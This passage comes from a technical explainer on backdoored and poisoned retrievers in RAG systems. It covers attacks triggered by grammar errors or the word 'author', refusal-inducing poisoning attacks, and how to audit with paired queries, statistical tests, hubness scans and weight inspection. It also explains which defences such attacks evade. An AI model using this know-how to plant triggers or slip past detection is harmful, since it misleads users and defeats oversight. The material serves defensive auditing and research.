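| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 0.25% | 10.33% | 3.94% | 32.92% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard, with altered passages removed from the negatives | 7.19% | 50.10% | 21.95% | 72.69% |
| 128 hard | 14.47% | 59.94% | 40.85% | 82.73% |

With hard negatives alone, the attack success rate in the top 50 on queries with errors was 82.73%, compared with 35.29% for the mixture of negatives that Karpukhin and colleagues had used. The toy losses suggest why. If 20% of training pairs contain errors, a batch of 128 holds about 25 altered passages. An altered question is then compared with many wrong passages that share its errors, so the retriever has to use topic to find the right one. Hard negatives come from clean text and don't share the question's errors. They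 are also on topic, so the retriever gains the most from detecting errors when it trains on them.

The fourth row tests this explanation directly, because it differs from the third only in that altered passages no longer serve as negatives. The top-five success rate rises from 10.33% to 50.10%. This is good evidence that faulty passages among the negatives weaken the backdoor, although Long and colleagues ran the comparison on only one question set.

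The rise from 35.29% to 82.73% overstates how much stronger the trigger became, because clean queries also returned planted passages far more often, 40.85% of the time instead of 3.74%. The gap between queries with and without errors grew only from about 32 to 42 points, though in the top five results it grew from about 12 to 45. A likely reason clean queries return planted passages is that the hard negatives contain no faulty passages for clean questions either, so the retriever never learns to rank such passages lower.

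This makes the strongest version of the backdoor the easiest to notice, if someone looks at the passages. Retrieval accuracy would not reveal it. On clean queries, the retriever trained on hard negatives alone had a correct passage in its top five for 60.24% of questions, slightly more than the untampered retriever's 59.50%, even though one clean query in seven returned a planted passage.

Leaving out hard negatives altogether reduced the attack's success rate to 3.45% in the top five results, but it also cut accuracy on clean queries by eight points, to 51.13%. Few operators would accept that loss to guard against an attack they have no particular reason to expect. Mixing in passages from the batch as negatives removes most of the vulnerability without reducing accuracy, so it is worth finding out how a retriever's supplier chose its negatives.

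### Verb forms, synonyms and prepositions

Long and colleagues also repeated the attack with one type of change at a time, again on WebQuestions.

| Type of change | Attack success, top 5 | Attack success, top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Word choice | 20.18% | 32.09% |
| Article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Singular or plural noun | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |

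Verb-form errors worked about nine times as well as preposition errors in the top five results. This may be because a sentence with a swapped preposition is often one that somebody could have written on purpose, which gives the encoders a weaker signal, but the experiment does not establish this. An audit that tests only preposition errors could therefore pass a retriever that fails badly on verb errors.

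The changes in the word-choice row replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. A question with a synonym in it can be correct English, so a grammar checker would not flag it. This version of the attack succeeded, which means that unusual but correct wording can serve as a trigger too.

Long and colleagues' findings seem to conflict on whether mixing error types strengthens the attack. Using only verb forms or only synonyms as triggers did better in the top five than the mixture of all 27 error types, which reached 12.50% on the same questions in the main experiment. Yet the attack became much weaker when they dropped the rarer substitutions from the mixture, and they concluded that a broad range of errors makes it more effective. A broad range clearly helps the attack cover more queries, because users make many different mistakes and a backdoor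 tied to verbs will miss most of them. It is less clear whether it also makes each error a more effective trigger.

### What the headline figures leave out

The 0.048% figure covers only the corpus. The attacker must also alter 20% of the training pairs, or nearly 11,800 for Natural Questions. The success rate generally rose with the share of altered pairs, though not between 15% and 30%, and was highest at 50%. Long and colleagues acknowledge that altering so much of the data would be easy to detect. Altering even 20% would be difficult if the operator collects its own examples, but much easier if it downloads a ready-made set.

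The main results also don't include an untampered retriever tested on queries with errors, which an auditor would want for comparison. An ordinary retriever might favour faulty passages for faulty queries to some degree, since these models already respond to surface features such as literal overlap, as *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* showed. Errors would probably also lower its accuracy. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) names misspelled queries as one of the main difficulties for dense retrieval in practice. So the fall in accuracy on Natural Questions from 67.37% to 47.89% combines the effect of the planted passages with any effect of the errors themselves, and the published figures for this retriever don't separate the two.

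An appendix to the later version includes the comparison for a different model, Contriever. On queries with errors, the untampered Contriever returned a planted passage in its top five 1.56% of the time and the backdoored one 8.86%. In the top 25, the rates were 8.86% and 35.54%. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the effect, but an auditor who expects an untampered retriever to score zero would raise false alarms. On clean queries, the backdoored Contriever found 76.93% of the correct passages in its top 100, down from 81.49% for the untampered model, a drop that a careful operator might notice.

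The main experiment took all the errors in its training pairs, planted passages and test queries from the same list of substitutions, so the success rates depend on the assumption that users make mistakes like those in the students' essays. Errors from a second collection, which Long and colleagues attribute to native speakers, were slightly less effective. Real search queries are often fragments such as "nash college", with no verb to get wrong. Nobody has published a test of the backdoor on mistakes that people made in real searches.

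It is also not known how often users make such mistakes. The later version cites 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 per 100 words in emails, from the proofreading company Grammarly and a marketing news site, as evidence that mistakes in queries are common. That is plausible, but these counts probably include punctuation and typing errors that the trigger doesn't cover. The attack's reach depends on the rate in queries. If one query in 20 contained a mistake that sets off the trigger, then at the success rate on Natural Questions, about 1% of all searches would return a planted passage because of the backdoor.

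Long and colleagues point out that every experiment was in English. The loss function works the same way in any language, so there is no reason to think other languages are safe. The strength of the effect would depend on which mistakes are common in a language and how clearly the encoders register them.

Finally, the attack works only if someone trains a retriever on the altered data. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026), a study of models that embed computer code, calls this assumption "strong and often unrealistic". It considers an attacker who poisons the encoder itself and releases it, so that developers who download it inherit the backdoor even if they train it further on clean data. Those developers could not find the backdoor by inspecting their own training data.

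### A supplied retriever and the word "author"

In September 2026, Xu, Hua and Xiao tested an attack of this kind on search agents (*Backdoor in the Loop*). The operator downloads a tampered checkpoint, a saved copy of a retriever's parameters, and uses it to search a corpus that the attacker can't alter. This matters for collections that the operator curates, such as official documentation or published research, where planting a passage would be difficult. The tampered retriever in this test responded to the word "author", whereas the earlier ones they describe responded to a chosen topic or to particular victims' questions.

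The researchers trained the retriever to rank barely relevant passages first whenever the word appeared. This pushes useful evidence out of the results without promoting any particular message, and the agent has to answer from the remaining passages, all of which are genuine.

They first inserted the word "author" into 1,000 questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. This test is artificial, because few people would type "author" in the middle of a question about something else. They then took 90 unaltered questions from each set that already contained the word, of the sort that begin "Who is the author of", and compared the tampered retriever with the original on them. The main grammar-error results lack this comparison.

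The table gives the F1 score of the agent's answers, which measures how closely their words match those of the reference answers. The last two columns give the number of questions with exact matches, calculated from the published percentages.

| Question set | Retriever | F1, original | F1, tampered | Exact answers out of 90, original | Exact answers out of 90, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
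| HotpotQA | E5 | 56.43 | 21.71 | 39 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 55.77 | 24.89 | 38 | 14 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 82.54 | 66.74 | 70 | 56 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 81.07 | 67.17 | 69 | 58 |

F1 fell in all four comparisons, by 13.9 to 34.7 points. The smallest drop corresponds to 11 fewer exact answers out of 90, so its size is rather uncertain. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger losses on HotpotQA to its need for evidence from several documents. The agent may also have answered some of the trivia questions correctly from what its language model learned in training, which can hide a fault in the retriever.

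Two features of the set-up affect how far the result applies to other systems. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might detect that the passages were irrelevant or need them less. The system also sent the user's original question to the retriever with every new search, so each search included the word "author". An agent that sends only its own rewritten queries could drop the trigger, or add it to a search for a user who never typed it.

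The measures that worked for planted passages would miss this backdoor. With no planted passages, the attack success rate would be zero however bad the answers became, and reading the corpus wouldn't help. An auditor has to check whether retrieval accuracy or answer quality drops on queries that contain the trigger, ideally by comparing the results with those of a retriever from another source.

As with grammar errors, the damage barely changes the overall average. Xu and colleagues found the trigger word "author" in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3.0% of questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions take several steps to answer. If 3% of a test set contained the word and F1 on those questions fell by 35 points, the average would fall by about one point. On questions without the trigger, the tampered retrievers already differed from the originals by up to 1.92 points in either direction.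 The researchers also trained versions that responded to "how", a word so common in ordinary questions that even a routine test would probably show the damage.

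## Designing an audit with paired queries

A trigger barely changes average results over ordinary queries, so an auditor has to test for it directly. One way is to send the system pairs of queries that ask the same thing but differ in one feature, such as a grammar mistake. If a planted passage appears for only one query in a pair, the feature probably triggered it, unless the results would have changed anyway. Most of the work in a paired audit is ruling out such unrelated changes.

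The auditor chooses topics, collects real queries, and writes variants of them. The auditor then runs each query and its variant under the same conditions, repeats the runs to measure random variation, and compares the top-k lists.

### Choosing topics and collecting queries

An operator can sample queries from its own logs. *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019) concludes that outsiders, who lack those logs, have no way to obtain a set of queries that is certain to be representative. The researchers picked popular queries, queries on which Google earns a lot from advertising (insurance and loans), and queries whose results could affect people's lives. These are also sensible queries to check for poisoning, because attackers want money or influence.

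Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, describe a procedure for choosing queries that outsiders can follow. They started with two Google Trends topics, "vaccine" and "vaccine controversies", followed the lists of related topics two levels deep, and merged similar topics, leaving eleven. For each topic, they took the top three queries on Google Trends and the top three suggestions in Amazon's search box, then filtered these to 48 queries on ten topics.

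This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it favours common wordings. Juneja and Mitra dropped very specific queries and kept one at random from near-identical pairs such as "flu shot" and "flu shots". Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, removed queries about pregnancy and baby care that matched after they had stripped word endings and common words such as "the". Such filtering makes sense for judging answers on a topic, but in a search for triggers it discards the differences that the audit is meant to test.

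Asking people what they would search for turns up rarer wordings. For *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit of searches for members of the US Congress, researchers paid 150 online workers $2 each and got 166 queries. They considered browser extensions too expensive and invasive, and Google Trends likely to miss local queries. The election audit *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) used 161 queries, 74 of them from Google Trends. The researchers added voters' own queries because the Trends list had too few partisan queries and too few about candidates.

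An audit needs more than one query per question. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) cites user studies that found more than 50 wordings for a single information need. The auditor should also keep the queries exactly as people typed them. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan used a language model to turn Reddit posts into 10,000 short questions, because Reddit's AI search tool refused about 75% of the full posts. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the model probably corrected many of the posters' mistakes, which would have removed any trigger in those mistakes.

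### Making variants that differ in one feature

Changing only one feature is harder than it looks. The table gives an example of each kind of pair and one way it can go wrong.

| Feature | Example pair | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Where did John Nash study?" / "Where did John Nash studied?" | Little, if the meaning stays clear |
| Spelling | "diarrhea in babies" / "diarrhoea in babies" | British spelling may favour British sites |
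| Accents | "síntomas de alergia" / "sintomas de alergia" | Some words change meaning: "papá" is a father, "papa" a potato |
| Script | "बुखार का इलाज" / "bukhar ka ilaj" (Hindi for "fever treatment") | People spell Hindi in Latin letters in several ways |
| Dialect | "my child has a fever" / "my wean has a fever" | In standard English, "wean" is a verb about feeding |
| Language | "is the flu vaccine safe" / "es segura la vacuna contra la gripe" | The set of pages that could answer the question |
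| Framing | "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" / "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" | A different page may really be the better match |

To build the framing pair, Hu and colleagues found 157 yes-or-no questions that sounded natural in neutral, positive and negative versions. Grammar variants need a separate set for each type of error, because Long and colleagues found that some types triggered a backdoor far more often than others.

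An auditor can make synthetic variants by editing a clean query, or collect natural ones that people have typed. With synthetic variants, the auditor controls exactly what changes and can make as many as the test needs. But they contain only the mistakes the auditor thought of, and an attacker may have used others as triggers. Natural variants show what users will encounter, but two people's wordings usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to one feature.

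Asking a language model to imitate users only partly solves this. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), a model produced varied queries by writing for different kinds of user. However, *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) recounts earlier comparisons in which model-written queries varied more in sentence structure than human ones and led to different evaluation results. Synthetic pairs are therefore better for testing whether a feature matters, and natural queries are better for estimating how many users it affects.

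Query variants in another language can be translated or collected from native speakers. Translation keeps the questions aligned, while native speakers' queries show what people actually type but may ask about different things. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) found that translated text differs from text originally written in a language, enough to distort evaluations of translation systems. Machine translation also tends to produce correct sentences, so a translated query set could miss a trigger that depends on a common mistake in the other language. A workable compromise is to ask native speakers to write a query for a described need, without showing them the English version.

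### Running each pair under the same conditions

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much Google's results change when the query stays the same. It compared source lists by rank-biased overlap, which is 0 when two lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical, and gives more weight to higher-ranked sources.

| What differed between the two searches | Ordinary results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
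|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Location (Austin or Newark) | 0.84 | 0.68 | – |
| Device (phone or desktop) | 0.79 | 0.53 | – |
| A cosmetic edit to the query | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Cosmetic edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark, lowered the overlap for ordinary results by 0.12 without any planted passages. An auditor who saw that drop after introducing a grammar mistake might find it suspicious, so a paired audit needs harmless edits as a control as well as exact repeats. The comparison is approximate, because the last row comes from 200 edited queries and the others from a sample of 100. Changing the device lowered the overlap by more than half as much as an edit did, so both queries in a pair should come from the same device.

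Fresh sessions, with no account and no history, isolate the effect of the query. Logged-in sessions are closer to what users see, but differences in history can be mistaken for effects of the query's wording. In a check on 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues found that automated searches matched results from a signed-in browser about as well as they matched each other (0.79 and 0.81 for ordinary results). This supports using automated sessions, although the signed-in results came from one person's profile.

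Paired queries are especially prone to carry-over, in which one search affects the results of the next, because the second query asks the same question moments after the first. Juneja and Mitra dealt with this by opening a new private window for every search and clearing the browser's stored data. When they tested logged-in accounts, they gave each control account a twin that did the same things, so any difference between the twins had to be noise. An auditor can use the same methods, and should also vary which query of a pair goes first.

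An auditor can test whether wording matters from one location, but needs several to make a claim about users in different places. Hu and colleagues found no significant differences between five locations, but they tested baby-care questions in English, and the result may not hold for news or other languages. The auditor should record both the page's code and what it displays, because Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that Google included in the code of results pages but did not show to users.

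### Repeating runs to measure random variation

Goyal and colleagues sent each of their 10,000 queries to Reddit's tool three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, two runs returned identical source lists in 41.8% of comparisons. For smaller communities the figure was 24.6%. When the lists did differ, they differed a lot: for the large communities, the median overlap was 0.26. (Overlap here is the number of shared sources divided by the number in either list.)

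The variation came almost entirely from retrieval. For the large communities, two runs gave nearly the same text 89.6% of the time when they used the same sources, but only once in 8,657 comparisons when the sources differed. An auditor should therefore save the source list from every run, because the written answers alone are not enough to tell whether retrieval or the language model caused a change.

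Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, sent 32 German-language prompts up to ten times each to four AI search engines. Sources from runs less than a day apart overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43 on average, depending on the subject. The overlap varied more between engines, from 0.23 for ChatGPT to 0.51 for Gemini. An auditor who runs each query only once on such a system can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of a small change in wording.

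Runs should also be close together in time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the full paper on the Washington University searches, reports an average overlap of only 0.157 between the sources cited for the same query on different dates. If an auditor ran all the clean queries in one week and all the faulty ones in the next, most of the difference could come from the change in date.

The simplest sound design is to send each version of a query at least twice, in random order, within a short period. The overlap between the results of two runs of the same version provides a baseline for noise, and the audit tests whether the overlap between different versions is lower. Repeats matter mainly for live systems and those in which a language model rewrites the query, because a retriever that the auditor runs on a fixed corpus normally returns the same list every time.

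### Comparing the top-k lists

Suppose the clean query returns passages A, B, C, D and E, in that order. A faulty version returns a planted passage P in either first or last place.

| Measure | Faulty query returns P, A, B, C, F | Faulty query returns A, B, C, F, P |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity: shared passages ÷ passages in either list | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Rank-biased overlap, scaled so that identical lists score 1 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
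| Change in rank of the shared passages | Each falls one place | None |
| Share of results that appear only for the faulty query | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Jaccard similarity ignores order, so it cannot distinguish a planted passage that everyone sees from one that few people reach. Rank-biased overlap can. It takes the share $A_d$ of the top $d$ results that the two lists have in common and averages it over every depth, with weights that shrink by a factor $w$, usually 0.9:

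$$\text{RBO}=(1-w)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} w^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Real lists are finite, and researchers handle the missing tail in different ways. Schulte and colleagues stopped the sum at the end of the shorter list, which gives two identical lists of ten a score of only 0.65. They took their low scores as a sign that the order of the sources had changed, but part of the shortfall comes from the formula. Auditors should say which version they used and avoid comparing scores between studies that used different ones.

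AI answers often cite different numbers of sources, which also lowers Jaccard similarity. Containment avoids this by dividing the number of shared sources by the length of the shorter list. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), a comparison of citations by several AI search engines, containment averaged 0.021, so unequal list lengths could not explain the low overlap.

Overlap scores alone are a poor way to detect planted passages. If a planted passage replaces one of five results and the other four stay the same, Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Grossman and colleagues measured almost the same score, 0.66, between two identical searches that produced AI Overviews. The results that appear for only one variant are more useful, because they give the auditor a short list of passages to read. In the example, the list contains the planted passage and the result it replaced, and the auditor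 has to read both to learn that the replaced result is harmless. Results that keep appearing only for faulty queries, across unrelated questions, deserve the closest look.

### How many queries to send

Suppose each query has a probability $s$ of returning at least one planted passage. The chance that $n$ queries all miss is $(1-s)^n$, so for a 99% chance of seeing at least one planted passage the auditor needs

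$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-s)}$$

The table applies this to the top-five success rates of Long and colleagues' backdoored retriever.

| Queries | Success rate | Queries needed | Passages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with errors | 18.92% | 22 | 110 |
| CuratedTREC, with errors | 8.79% | 51 | 255 |
| WebQuestions, with preposition errors only | 2.22% | 206 | 1,030 |
| Natural Questions, clean | 0.53% | 867 | 4,335 |

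An auditor who sent only 22 clean queries would have an 89% chance of seeing nothing.

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but 22 faulty versions of one question are not, because they share a topic and probably many of the same results. In the extreme case where the five versions of each question always succeed or fail together, the auditor needs 22 different questions, for a total of 110 queries.

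It also assumes that the auditor recognises a planted passage on sight. Long and colleagues knew which passages they had planted. If an auditor recognised only half of them, the effective success rate would fall to about 9.5% and the number of queries would rise from 22 to 47. It helps to have two people label the passages without knowing which query returned them, and to measure how often they agree. Three people who judged for Hu and colleagues whether two answers contradicted each other had an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 for two people judging relevance. Judging whether a passage is planted is probably at least as hard as judging whether two answers conflict.

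The evidence for a trigger is the difference in results between clean and faulty versions of the same queries. Seeing a planted passage is not enough, because the untampered retriever also returned one for 0.53% of clean queries. The planted texts were altered Wikipedia passages that occasionally suited a question. An auditor who finds one after 867 clean queries has learned that it is in the corpus, but nothing about the retriever.

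### Testing the difference

McNemar's test suits this kind of result. It uses only the pairs in which one version returned a planted passage and the other did not. If the feature has no effect, such a pair is equally likely to go either way. If there are six such pairs and only the faulty version returned a planted passage in all six, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. With five pairs it is 0.063, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

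At the Natural Questions rates, 22 pairs would produce about four such cases, which is enough to see a planted passage but not to establish a trigger. About 50 pairs give roughly a 90% chance of a significant result, if the outcomes of the two versions are otherwise unrelated.

Overlap scores need a different test because they are not yes-or-no outcomes. For each question, the auditor subtracts the overlap between versions from the overlap between repeats of the same version. A permutation test then randomly flips the signs of these differences thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the real one. The auditor counts questions rather than runs, because ten runs of one query are not ten independent observations. For the same reason, *Scoring With the Engine* kept each prompt's results together when resampling the data to calculate margins of error.

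Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. With 12 features and a 0.05 threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% if no feature matters and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0042. A significant result on McNemar's test then requires at least nine cases in one direction if there are none in the other, which takes about 75 pairs per feature for roughly the same 90% chance of detection.

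The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The auditor sorts the 12 results from the smallest probability to the largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/12, the second with 0.05 × 2/12, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that is at or below its threshold. If the smallest three are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.011 and the rest are large, the auditor accepts all three, but would accept only the first under Bonferroni. Goyal and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It works well for choosing features to investigate further, but Bonferroni is safer for supporting an accusation.

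A significant gap can still have an innocent explanation. *Out of Style* (2025) found that ordinary RAG systems answered worse when queries were rewritten to be less formal, more polite, harder to read or ungrammatical. On PopQA, one of its four question sets, scores fell by 18.64% on average. An operator can check for this effect by running the same pairs through an untampered retriever and comparing the two gaps. Outsiders testing a live search engine have no untampered copy, so they have to rely on the harmless edits and on reading the passages.

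### Triggers nobody thought to test

Auditors do not know the trigger, and each feature they test requires another 50 to 75 pairs. Long and colleagues rejected automatic grammar correction as a defence partly because an operator would have to know that grammar was the problem. Single-word triggers are even harder to find. "Author", the trigger in Xu and colleagues' search-agent experiment, occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so an auditor would need 574 randomly chosen questions for a 99% chance of including at least one that contains it.

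In a practical audit, the auditor first runs a large, varied set of natural queries and looks for any word, topic or type of error that goes with odd results. The auditor then tests each suspected trigger on new pairs of queries, because using the same queries to find a pattern and confirm it would make chance patterns look real. A clean audit shows only that the features it tested did not act as triggers at the rates it could detect.

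### Languages and countries that audits miss

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. Of the 175 audits for which language mattered, 132 (75.4%) covered English and 15 covered German, the next most common language. Five covered Chinese, and none explicitly covered Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. The United States featured in 100 audits, and Germany, the next most common country, featured in 24. Sixty-seven audits examined Google Search, and four examined Baidu, the Chinese search engine.

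The review covers work published up to the end of 2024 and relies on an English-language search, although searches in six other languages found very little. Another 17 audits used mixtures of languages that the review doesn't list, so a few may have included Hindi. The audits mostly tested for bias and misinformation, not planted passages. But nearly all of them would have missed a passage that appears only for Hindi queries, so an auditor can't assume that someone has already checked.

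Adding a language does not by itself make an audit sound, as Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own work in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. They translated 500 English queries from Bing users into Chinese with Google Translate and sent both versions to both search engines. A native speaker checked 100 translations and found that all preserved the meaning, but did not check whether a Chinese speaker would have typed them. The researchers warn that translation may have changed wording, ambiguity or cultural context.

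The researchers list several other limits. They ran the Google searches from a logged-in account with an English interface and searched Baidu from Milan, so the Baidu results may differ from what users in mainland China see. All the data came from one period, 20 June to 10 July 2026. Of the 500 queries, 325 were general knowledge and only 10 concerned technology and media, so results for the smaller topics are less reliable. Baidu produced an AI overview for just 20 of the English queries, so the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of the search engine.

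They also caution that they had no baseline for their overlap scores, so a low score does not prove that the overlap was unusually low. The choice of measure also affects the comparison. For Chinese queries, Baidu's overviews cited 443 different sites and Google's cited 2,843, with 103 in common. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.032, but it could not have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had cited all of Baidu's sites. Containment, the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger one, is 23%. For Google in Chinese and Google in English, Jaccard similarity is almost the same, at 0.034, but containment is only 7%. By Jaccard similarity, changing the search engine seems to matter about as much as changing the language, but by containment, Google's Chinese results had much more in common with Baidu's than with Google's English results.

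## Checking the corpus and the retriever for planted passages

An auditor with inside access can inspect the stored passages, the queries as the retriever receives them, and the retriever itself, while an outsider has to infer these from search results. Each check detects some attacks and misses others, and researchers have tried few of these checks on passages that appear only for certain queries.

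### Odd text and long embeddings

The simplest corpus check uses a language model to score how predictable each passage is. Long and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score 210,000 Wikipedia passages, 100 passages with grammar errors, and ten garbled passages made with the method of Zhong and colleagues. The garbled passages' scores were far from those of the ordinary passages, but the scores of the passages with grammar errors were not, probably because at most about one word in ten was wrong, which barely changes a passage's average score.

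Fluent planted text can look more normal than genuine text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that against PoisonedRAG, whose planted passages come from a language model, this filter had an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. AUC is the chance that the filter rates a random planted passage as odder than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. An auditor could reverse the filter and flag the smoothest text, which would raise the AUC on MS MARCO to 0.88, but this would also flag well-edited pages and other text written with AI help.

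Checking embedding length is just as limited. Capping the length stopped Zhong and colleagues' attack on Contriever, but Long and colleagues found that passages with grammar errors had embeddings of ordinary length. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, which ranked passages by cosine similarity, neither a length filter nor a predictability filter changed the success rate of any of 13 attacks by more than four percentage points.

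Attackers can also weaken the signals that detectors rely on, as Li, Lupart and colleagues showed for predictability.

### Passages that come up too often

A passage meant to reach many people has to appear in the results for many queries, so an operator can look for one by counting how often each passage is retrieved. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that does this. Its queries come from the centres of clusters of passages, from randomly chosen passages and, where available, from real users. The scanner records how often each passage reaches the top k results, then measures how far that rate is from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median. The median works better here than an average because a few extreme passages would raise the average and so look less unusual.

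The scanner also sorts the queries into $n$ clusters by meaning and checks how widely each passage's appearances are spread. If a share $p_c$ of them comes from cluster $c$, the spread is

$$-\frac{\sum_c p_c \ln p_c}{\ln n}$$

The score is 0 when all of a passage's appearances come from one cluster and 1 when they are evenly divided among clusters. A legitimate passage about mortgage rates should score near 0, while one that comes up equally for mortgages, football and recipes would score near 1.

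Habler and colleagues tested the scanner on three collections, two of them made up of images. The 0.2% of items with the highest suspicion scores included 90% of the planted ones, and the top 0.4% included all of them. Some legitimate passages are also retrieved unusually often, so a high score justifies reading a passage but doesn't prove that someone planted it.

A passage aimed at one topic can escape this check. Suppose 1% of all queries concern vaccines, and a planted passage reaches the top results for half of them. It then appears for 0.5% of all queries, too few to stand out against the 2% to 5% that Habler and colleagues give as normal. Among vaccine queries alone, the rate is 50%. In their tests, scanning one topic at a time found every targeted item that the overall scan had missed. But the auditor has to group queries in a way that matches the trigger, and grouping them by topic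 would not isolate queries with grammar errors.

Even a scan of faulty queries would struggle to detect the grammar-error backdoor, because the attacker planted 10,000 passages. On Natural Questions, 18.92% of faulty queries returned a planted passage in the top five. If each of those queries returned only one, the average planted passage would appear about once in 53,000 faulty queries, too rarely to stand out.

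Retrievers also hardly ever return some passages. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Wikipedia passages about people, places and things reached the top 50 of 800 candidates for related queries. Contriever returned them about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Small models given only a passage's embedding could partly predict this rate, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers. An operator could use such predictions before indexing to find subjects on which legitimate passages are likely to rank low. A planted passage has less competition on those subjects, and a missing correct passage is weak evidence of an attack. The paper did not test planted passages.

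### Rewriting the query before the search

If a grammar error triggers a planted passage, removing the error before the search should keep the retriever from returning the passage. Long and colleagues tested this in their smaller WebQuestions experiment by asking ChatGPT to paraphrase the questions that contained errors.

| Queries sent to the backdoored retriever | Attack success, top 5 | Attack success, top 50 |
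|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15% | 1.43% |
| With errors | 6.59% | 15.26% |
| With errors, then paraphrased | 0.10% | 1.33% |

Paraphrasing removed the effect completely, but Long and colleagues considered it an impractical defence because developers would have to add the step before they knew of an attack. They also warned that a paraphrase could change the user's meaning.

The first objection now applies to fewer systems, because many rewrite queries for reasons unrelated to security. Google's AI Mode and research agents do this, and a chatbot that searches has to rewrite follow-ups such as "what about children?" because they make little sense on their own. Zhang, Xin and colleagues built a conversational system that rewrites each query using the dialogue so far. They found that existing attacks worked less well on it, and they attribute this to the rewriting.

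These studies do not report how many deployed systems rewrite queries, so an auditor has to check whether the system being audited does. A company's internal document search may pass on exactly what the user typed. A system that rewrites queries may also pass on the original, as the search agent that Xu and colleagues tested did with every new search. The auditor can check this in the operator's logs if they hold both the typed query and the text that reached the retriever. The auditor should also test the retriever directly, because a rewriting step can hide a backdoor that will work again if someone later removes the step.

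The second objection has more support. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues includes three attacks that try to make a system refuse to answer any query that contains a chosen phrase. The table shows how paraphrasing affected them on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Refusals, no defence | Refusals, paraphrased | Correct answers, no defence | Correct answers, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
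| AgentPoison | 99% | 48% | 1% | 44% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 34% | 65% | 66% |
| Phantom | 0% | 30% | 99% | 69% |

Paraphrasing the questions halved the success of AgentPoison and did nothing against BadRAG. Phantom failed completely without a defence, but after paraphrasing, the system refused 30% of the questions. The paraphrasing may have spoiled some questions or brought planted text into the results, and the published figures do not show which.

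Paraphrasing a question doesn't help against passages that match its meaning, because the new wording means the same thing. The version of PoisonedRAG that needs no access to the retriever succeeded 62% of the time whether or not questions were paraphrased. Query rewriting is therefore useful against triggers in the wording, mainly mistakes that a rewriter would naturally correct, while a word such as "author" might survive.

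### Comparing the retriever with a clean one

A corpus check can't find a backdoor like the one Xu and colleagues built, because that attack plants no passages in the corpus. Running the paired queries through both the suspect retriever and an untampered one can expose it.

Most of the computing time for this check goes to embedding the corpus again, which Mohanty and colleagues did at about 1,000 passages per second on a single workstation graphics card. At that speed, 21 million passages would take about six hours.

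The clean retriever should have different training data, because two models trained on the same altered public dataset could share the backdoor.

A second retriever can also expose garbled planted passages, since text tuned to one model rarely ranks high with another. This check is less useful against fluent, on-topic passages, which any competent retriever is likely to return.

Some detectors look for a backdoor inside the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that compares the suspect model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the model it was built from, without running the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the weight changes respond to that token and how unusual this is compared with about five clean models built from the same base. In one example, the trigger was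 "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

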